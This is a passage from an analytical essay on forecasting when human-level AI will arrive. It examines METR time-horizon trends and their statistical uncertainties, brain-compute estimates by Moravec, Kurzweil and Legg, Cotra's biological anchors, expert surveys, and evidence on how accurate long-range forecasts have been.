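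A second system would have helped considerably. METR's original series gives GPT-3 a horizon of about nine seconds. The growth from GPT-2's two seconds to nine in 15 months implies a doubling time of 7.1 months, and extending that rate from GPT-3 to February 2026 gives a horizon of nearly two hours. This forecast is too low by a factor of about six, a fairly small error for extrapolating almost six years from two points. But nobody could have made it in 2020, because METR's tasks and human timings did not exist yet, and people only later worked out which measure would make GPT-2 a useful starting point.

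### Faster doubling

The doubling time depends heavily on which years a forecaster uses. Kwa and colleagues found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and found about 196 days, or 6.4 months, for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated 4.2 months using METR's 80 percent horizon, which may not grow at the same rate as the 50 percent horizon.

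Part of the difference is real. The series bends upward around 2024, when developers were learning to train models to reason. The bend did not require ever larger training runs. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by Kokotajlo's organization, AI Futures Project, guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had made a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. A forecaster who expected progress only from larger runs would have expected much less that year.

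Some of the apparent acceleration may be noise, because rates from short periods depend much more on each measurement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of one hour in METR's January table. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 3.2 months, or 4.0 months with the lower value of 7 hours and 11 minutes for Opus 4.6. Using the lower value added only 0.3 months to the doubling time since GPT-2. A forecaster has to choose between a long series that averages over several methods and a recent one that reflects current methods but is much less certain.

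Measuring the newest models has also become harder. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A lower limit can show that progress has continued, but it is not enough to calculate the rate of progress.

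### Correcting the curve

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its calculation. An extra term in the curve fitting had penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve somewhat too flat. This overstated the performance of strong models and understated that of weak ones. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. This hardly affects the trend since GPT-2, because 20 percent is about a third of one doubling, and horizons have doubled more than fourteen times since then.

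In its analysis of the correction, METR also reports that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though its record would have been strictly better. Its failures on a few very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it stays above 50 percent for longer tasks. METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

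The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones METR has overestimated, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for it lowered them by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

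### Objections to the tasks

METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. It has about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. Even a few tasks can change a model's horizon considerably. Opus 4.6 did so well on five public tasks in open-ended machine learning research that removing all the public tasks cut its horizon by 40 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the five tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at that kind of work.

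Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR wrote that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest under timed conditions. METR replies that the trend doesn't require accurate values for each task, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. That argument is convincing for the slope since 2019 but less so for the recent acceleration, which a colleague warns in METR's note could be distorted by systematic errors in the long tasks.

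Critics also object that the tasks are unlike real work. They are self-contained, have clear goals, and can be checked by a program. Most jobs require knowledge of a particular company or project, and most projects that take months require working with other people. METR concedes all of this and adds that developers can turn any automatically gradable task into training material, so models may do better on such tasks than on comparable work elsewhere. The price of a job may not track its difficulty for AI. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, and a job's pay did not correlate with how often the models completed it. The reason is still unknown, according to METR's note.

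The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is only about two minutes, according to the note. If the weaker skills improve at the same rate as the stronger ones, and horizons double every six months, a factor of 40 to 100 amounts to a delay of about three years. If the weaker skills improve more slowly, the gap will grow. A trend in software tasks cannot show which will happen, and human-level AI as defined here requires both the weaker and the stronger skills.

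### Data that fit several futures

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) raises the most serious problem for long forecasts. This statistical reanalysis treats METR's tasks like exam questions, giving each model an ability and each task a difficulty. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The reanalysis fits four curves for how ability changes over time. One is a straight line, meaning that horizons double at a constant rate. Two bend upward, and one levels off.

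All four fit the existing data about equally well, but they disagree about the future:

| Curve | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, bending upward | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, bending upward | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages, and for the farther target the 95 percent ranges begin 13 to 18 months before the average and end 15 to 31 months after it. Those ranges are probably too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact.

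Someone involved in METR's work replied that the reanalysis had used only recent models. He thought that most of the alternative curves would fit badly once the data went back to GPT-2, and that a straight line or a slight upward bend would fit best. When the older models were added, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though they all fitted the bend around 2024 poorly. The reanalysis's author doubted that the oldest data were worth including. This limits forecasting from GPT-2, because even with seven years of later models to compare it with, its score does little to show whether the trend will speed up or flatten.

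The same reanalysis claimed that METR's 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long. That criticism has held up less well. People at or near METR replied that the reanalysis had misdescribed METR's method, and its author agreed. A statistician who had built a similar model for METR got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as the official ones. Both analyses used the same results, so the published figures for reliability above 50 percent are best treated as very rough.

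METR accepts in its note that horizons might eventually grow faster than exponentially. It cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which one setting controls how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that setting moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data on the right value. METR stands by the narrower claim that horizons on software and research tasks doubled about every six or seven months over the long run.

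### A second trend

METR has so few tasks that it helps to compare its trend with one from different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, much as the reanalysis combined tasks. A model that does well on difficult benchmarks gets a high score even if it was never tested on the easy ones. Each benchmark saturates within a few years, but the index can still put old and new models on the same scale as long as a chain of overlapping tests connects them.

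By Epoch AI's figures, the highest score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and 24.7 in the next 21. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. This only partly supports METR's finding of a bend at about that time, because both trends describe many of the same models and developers optimize heavily for programming and mathematics.

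The two measures have differed since then. The index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024, with no clear sign of further acceleration, and it can still rank models that are too capable for METR's tasks to measure. But its points have no meaning outside the index. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 shows only that it did better on these benchmarks than a model with 150, whereas a horizon of 12 hours at least describes a length of human work.

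## How far away human level is

To get a date from a trend, forecasters must first decide which point on it counts as human level. The straight-line fit to METR's data reaches a horizon of 125 years nearly four years after it reaches one of a month, and measuring the models more carefully would not settle which horizon counts as human level. Forecasters have tried to set the endpoint using the brain's computing power, researchers' judgment of how far their fields have come, and the length of task that a machine can finish.

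### The computing power of a brain

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to interpret camera images in real time. His adviser, McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought a machine would need about as much computing power as a brain. If Moravec was right, a forecaster could estimate the brain's computing power and then estimate when computers would match it.

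Moravec's best-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He says the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of that rate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. The check is weak, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

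Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his estimate and his date had changed:

| Period | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | A million linked chips, built with an effort like the Apollo program's | About ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Late 1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
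| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

Moravec's date slipped partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, and partly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for an expensive machine. In 1998 he asked why anybody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when millions of real ones were available. AI companies have since spent far more than that on single training runs, because they can copy the trained model for millions of users. Moravec had also expected large computers at the factory to do the training and cheap robots to run the copies.

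Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, close to his figure for a brain, but there was no human-level AI to run on it. He had argued that software would keep pace with hardware, based on his own field of robotics, where programs running at 1 million instructions per second could follow a white line and programs running at 100 million could follow a road. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer progress depended on. If it was the typical researcher's, he wrote, a laboratory could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. AI companies have partly done this by concentrating computing power in a few very large training runs, though they have also hired more researchers.

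Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts reconstructs it in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, or about 10¹⁶ each. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the early 2030s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's production would match the capacity of all human brains combined. He placed the "singularity", a profound transformation of human abilities, around 2045, when a year's production would be a billion times greater. AI Impacts notes that he gave no clear reason for choosing a factor of a billion.

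Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, when he thought a computer would pass the Turing test. He accepted that hardware was not enough and thought brain research would provide the software. He argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially, but he never estimated how long the remaining research would take, so his date was really based on hardware progress. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also describes his 2029 machine as a product of reverse engineering the brain. Language models instead became fluent by learning from text.

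Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has kept nearly the same date for human-level AI for longer than almost anyone. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reports that Legg expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range from 2018 to 2036. Legg started from the forecast that computers doing 10¹⁸ operations per second would be commonplace by 2020, but the first computer to reach that speed in the official rankings did so in 2022. In 2011 he still gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2028, but a 90 percent chance only by 2050.

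Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all predicted human-level AI in or near the 2020s, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They all relied on the same trend in computing, and because that trend is exponential, even large differences in their estimates of the computing power needed change the predicted date only slightly. Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power of one brain is a hundred times Moravec's, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, it would be reached only about seven years later.

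### Cotra's biological anchors

A brain's computing power might indicate how much computing power a human-level program needs to run, but not how much computation developers need to train it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the computation needed for training. Her estimate was for transformative AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary by her colleague Holden Karnofsky, defines as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

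The main formula of Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

- *F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for less refined designs.
- *P* is the number of parameters. She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's connections.
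- *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. She took its form from scaling laws, with *α* about 0.8.
- *H* is the horizon, the amount of experience in each example before it becomes clear whether the model did well. When a model predicts the next word, this takes about a second. When it plans a long project, it could take years.

*H* was her largest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so the median training requirement ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. The lower figure roughly matches a horizon of 32 seconds (the middle of her short range) and 22 trillion examples (a median that a commenter on her later update attributes to the report), since 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ is about 7 × 10³⁰. A horizon of one year would multiply this by a million.

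Cotra used these estimates for three of her six "anchors", one each for short, medium and long horizons. The other three were based on the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then estimated when a developer could afford the required computation, given falling hardware prices, growing budgets and algorithms that need less computation for the same performance.

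Cotra's model gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. A comparison by Epoch AI shows how much the model's endpoint contributes to the forecast. Davidson's prior, which has no endpoint, gives 6 percent by 2030 and 11 percent by 2050, while Cotra's model gives 8 percent and 47 percent. The two barely differ until the projected computing power gets near Cotra's anchors.

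In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. The first reason she listed was that she had changed the target. She had originally imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. This target also requires less long-horizon training. In addition, she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which is about eight years of progress at the rate she assumed for hardware prices. Only part of the ten-year change therefore came from new information about the speed of progress.

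### How Cotra's inputs turned out

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares some of the report's inputs with what happened, using a 2025 report card by John Crox that takes its figures from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, which is impressive because she wrote before the boom in data centers. Her large error was in algorithms, where she expected the computation needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year and the measured factor was about 3.

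Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months, or falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered this rate because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on the abilities that matter. But progress on AlexNet's fairly easy task had been slower than later progress at the frontier. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

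Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's central endpoint at about twelve orders of magnitude. If physical computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch measured, and algorithms improve 1.3-fold, the combined growth is 4.7-fold and covering that distance takes 18 years. If algorithms improve 3-fold, it takes less than 12. The mistake about algorithms therefore changes the date by roughly six years, even if growth never slows. The retrospective compares expected growth of 3.6-fold with actual growth of 10.7-fold, which suggests a larger effect. But it uses 3.6 both for measured growth in physical computing power and for the overall growth Cotra expected, so the comparison is hard to rely on.

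When Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model, the median became 2030. It is too early to count this corrected forecast as a success, because the checks cover only the rates and no developer has trained a model with anything close to 10³¹ operations. Models offer some evidence about the horizon. Most of their training still consists of predicting the next fragment of text, yet by early 2026 the best could finish tasks that take people many hours. Long tasks do not seem to require equally long training examples, which favors the lower end of Cotra's range.

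### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, but denied that anyone could use the brain to predict when it would arrive. He argued that a machine built on different principles may use computation quite differently from a brain, and that researchers who find the current route too expensive will look for a cheaper one. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, paraphrases him as predicting that someone will publish a biological estimate that puts AI thirty years away when it is really two years away.

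Open Philanthropy offers a partial answer in the same summary, replying that Cotra's method would also have pointed to around 2050 if used in earlier years. If so, her date does not recede over time as Good's did. Karnofsky gave a different defense in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If training a brain-sized model on enough data would work, he argues, then AI should arrive no later than the year someone can afford it, and a cheaper method would only bring it forward.

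Karnofsky's defense is the better one because it allows for the possibility that researchers will find a shortcut. But a bound holds only if the expensive method would work, which the anchors assume. A bound near 2050 also does not settle whether human-level AI will arrive within twenty years of GPT-2.

So far Yudkowsky looks right about the direction of the error but less right about its cause. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI advanced faster because the existing approach produced results quickly, without the kind of new paradigm he expected. It considers the introduction of reasoning models in 2024 too small a change to count as one. That may understate their importance, since progress in mathematics and programming seems to have depended on reasoning training, which Cotra's formula did not describe.

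### Asking how far a field has come

Hanson based his estimate on researchers' judgments rather than on comparisons with the brain. Over several years, he asked about a dozen AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved toward human level in the previous twenty years. The typical answer, he reported on his blog in 2012, was 5 to 10 percent, and most saw no sign of acceleration.

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time is 20 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years. That gives 180 years for 10 percent and 380 years for 5 percent. This calculation puts human-level AI within the next twenty years only if researchers say that their field has covered at least half the distance.

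The question has the advantage of asking experts about work they have watched rather than about the future. But a fraction of a distance depends on the scale used to measure it, and the choice of scale can change the answer greatly. Suppose the endpoint is a task horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours seven years later. Measured in hours, that is 7 percent of the way, and at a constant rate the rest would take another 90 years. Measured in doublings, it is 14.4 out of 18.2, or 79 percent, and at a constant rate of doubling the rest would take less than two years.

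Researchers who answered Hanson had probably not chosen between these scales. They were also judging methods that neural networks were about to replace, so even an accurate sense of the past twenty years would have misled language researchers about future progress. Hanson's result is more useful for fields that have moved slowly. Human-level AI has to do the full range of cognitive work, so it can't arrive until the slowest field reaches human level.

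### One month of work, or no limit

METR usually extrapolates to a horizon of one working month. Its original trend reaches that point in about 2030, and more recent rates reach it about two years sooner. Many useful projects take less than a month, so this is a reasonable threshold for economic importance, but it is below human level because people also finish projects that last years. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI might not need a horizon of years, since a series of workers who each stay less than a year can still complete a long project. But those workers hand over what they have learned, and METR's tasks do not test whether AI can do the same.

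Some forecasters argue that human-level AI would have no finite horizon, because it could do anything a person can do with a success rate of at least 50 percent, however long the task. To get from 12 hours to no limit in a finite time, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes this possibility. Let each doubling take *d* times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes *T* months, all the remaining doublings together take *T* + *Td* + *Td*² + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*) when *d* is less than 1. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, with six months for the next doubling, the formula gives these waiting times:

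| *d* | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to an unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 months | Never |
| 0.98 | 22 months | 25 years |
| 0.92 | 20 months | 6 years 3 months |
| 0.85 | 18 months | 3 years 4 months |

The value of *d* hardly affects when AI will handle a month of work, but it determines whether the horizon becomes unlimited in 2029, in 2051 or never. In the project's full model, raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

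There is also a good argument against an unlimited horizon. Longer tasks give a system more chances to make a mistake it cannot undo. If the chance of such a mistake is *ε* per hour, the 50 percent horizon is about 0.69/*ε* hours. A 12-hour horizon corresponds to a 6 percent chance per hour, and a one-month horizon to about 0.4 percent. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but the horizon becomes unlimited only if the error rate falls to zero.

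People make irreversible mistakes too, so human-level AI would only need to fail no more often than they do. That suggests comparing a model's success rate with people's at each task length and finding where the model falls behind. With current data, the answer is very unstable. For Claude Opus 4.5, the fitted curves for the model and for people cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If better-paid testers would have done twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves cross at 36 minutes. METR would need many more long tasks, and people with good reasons to finish them, before anyone could use human performance as an endpoint.

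### How the definition changes the date

In the largest modern survey, the forecast date depended heavily on how the question was worded. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task, and separately when all occupations would be fully automatable. The median answer was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second, according to Sarma and colleagues.

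A gap of 69 years is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' explanation that part of the gap arises because full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. A more likely explanation is that "every task" brings to mind a list of tests, while "all occupations" brings to mind surgeons, plumbers and managers. If so, respondents did not already have a single date in mind when they answered.

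Both dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. Asking about the same definition in different ways also shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years. The 13-year change is therefore about as large as the effect of wording, though a change of that size is better evidence of a real shift in opinion when the wording has stayed the same.

Forecasts from 2026 differ just as much. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, asks when a system will pass specified sets of tests. The Metaculus dates below come from a July 2026 copy of its question list. Legg now distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI", according to The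 Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median or most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Legg | AI does the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 2028 |
| The Decoder, on Legg | AI covers all human cognition, including new scientific theories | Three to six years after that |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests without robotics | August 2028 |
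| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, default settings | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

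The last two rows are conditional on general intelligence arriving before 2100, and the panel put the chance of that at 80 percent. The experts' unconditional chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent (half of 80 percent), and their unconditional median is later than 2050.

Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Superintelligence is a harder target than matching good professionals, yet the AI Futures Project puts it more than a decade earlier. The project assumes that horizons will grow faster than exponentially and that AI will speed up its own development. Anyone who doubts either assumption will get a later date from the same measurements. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

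Legg has kept the same forecast date but changed what it refers to. In 2009 he predicted "human-level AI" for about 2028. He now predicts the minimal version for 2028 and the full version, which is closer to human-level AI in the sense used here, between 2031 and 2034.

### Claims that human level has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that general intelligence had already arrived with the language models of the time, because one model could handle many subjects, languages and tasks, including some that its developers had not planned. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was general-purpose even though later machines surpassed it. This is a sensible use of "general", but it sets no standard of quality, so a system can be general in this sense and still do many tasks worse than a person.

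The dispute returned in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, depended on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported a score of 62.7 percent with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 percent with features designed by OpenAI to manage which information stays available to the model as it works. Six months earlier, no leading model had reached 1 percent.

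People also take notes when they solve puzzles, so the higher score is not obviously unfair. Even so, the foundation said it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence, and Gary Marcus disputed that it was. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, has proposed a stricter standard, under which general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

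By the definition used here, human-level AI had not clearly arrived by October 2026. Near-perfect scores on one kind of puzzle do not show competence across the full range of cognitive work, and METR had found much shorter time horizons for using a computer by sight than for software work. Agents also did poorly at judging research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

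### Beyond human level

Measures based on human performance stop working once AI passes it. METR cannot time a person on a task that no person can do, and a test with answers written by people has a maximum score. Chess avoids the problem because programs can play each other and the rules determine who wins, so ratings extend far above the best human's. Some mathematics is similar, since a program can check a formal proof that no person could have found. Nobody has a comparable test for running a government or choosing which scientific question to study.

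A forecast of superhuman AI therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research, as Good expected when he wrote of an "explosion". Cotra's 2022 update gives the example of an AI scientist that people would need ten more years to build. If AI made the field ten times faster, the work would take one year. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson added this effect to Cotra's model in 2023, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

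How much AI speeds up research depends on the work it cannot do. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of research work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90 percent makes research ten times as fast. The real gain would be smaller because experiments take time and need computing power. Legg said in 2011 that improvement beyond human level could be very fast, or could be impossible if each gain in intelligence required disproportionately more computation.

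Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and without supervision, the formula would give a gain of at most 35 percent. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long timelines once 50 percent of AI research is automated. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

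The evidence that AI improves results is weaker than the evidence that it increases activity. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interpreted the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's index of capabilities was rising at about the same rate as in late 2024, although AI was doing much more of the work.

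A steady index is evidence against a large acceleration so far, but only weak evidence about the next few years. Companies release models months after doing most of the research behind them, and in February Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research. If AI-led research speeds up progress, the effect should appear first in models released in 2027.

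## What separates a forecast from speculation

A prediction that human-level AI will arrive in twenty years rests on estimates that nobody can check for a long time. Whether to trust it at all depends partly on whether people have ever predicted anything complicated that far ahead.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades measuring how well experts predict political events. In 2015 he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He had also collected forecasts that looked 25 years ahead, and by 2022 all of them could be checked. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how they turned out.

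In 1988, thirteen forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a similar list and judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock counted people as experts if the subject was a large part of their professional work. He gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

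| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 | Nuclear, 25 | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 | Borders, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always the true average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The last row has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequency of changes, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear experts' error at 25 years was still only half as large. They had given an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that went nuclear in that time and 9 percent to the others. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, compares pairs of countries in which one went nuclear within 25 years and the other didn't. Specialists had given the higher probability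 to the one that did about 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for generalists. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders.

This is evidence of long-range skill, but there is less of it than it appears from the table. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, and the scores count them repeatedly because the lists and periods overlap. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A skeptic can object that any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden. The experts also did better than generalists on the three hard cases, but three cases are too few to show much.

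### Forecasts of technology

Technology forecasts are closer to the present subject, but their accuracy is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) describes Muehlhauser's search for past exercises that could show how accurate forecasts of ten years or more are. He learned little, partly because most forecasters had stated no probabilities, so a reader could not tell how confident they had been when they were wrong. Usually nobody had made a simple forecast to compare with theirs, and even the best-known exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the results.

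In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45 of the 100 had come true. The experts rated "pervasive business use of computers" high and human hibernation very low. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with at most about half in any other field.

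Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication were steadily getting better and cheaper. That supports forecasting from measured trends, but the evidence comes from only one field out of nine. Businesses could use computers widely once existing kinds of machine became cheap enough, but human-level AI requires abilities that no machine had in 1967, and falling prices alone would not supply them.

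Expertise seems to have helped little in older forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in a technology predicted it no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as in the grading of Kokotajlo's essay.

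The most direct evidence on AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI:

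| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a 57-subject exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

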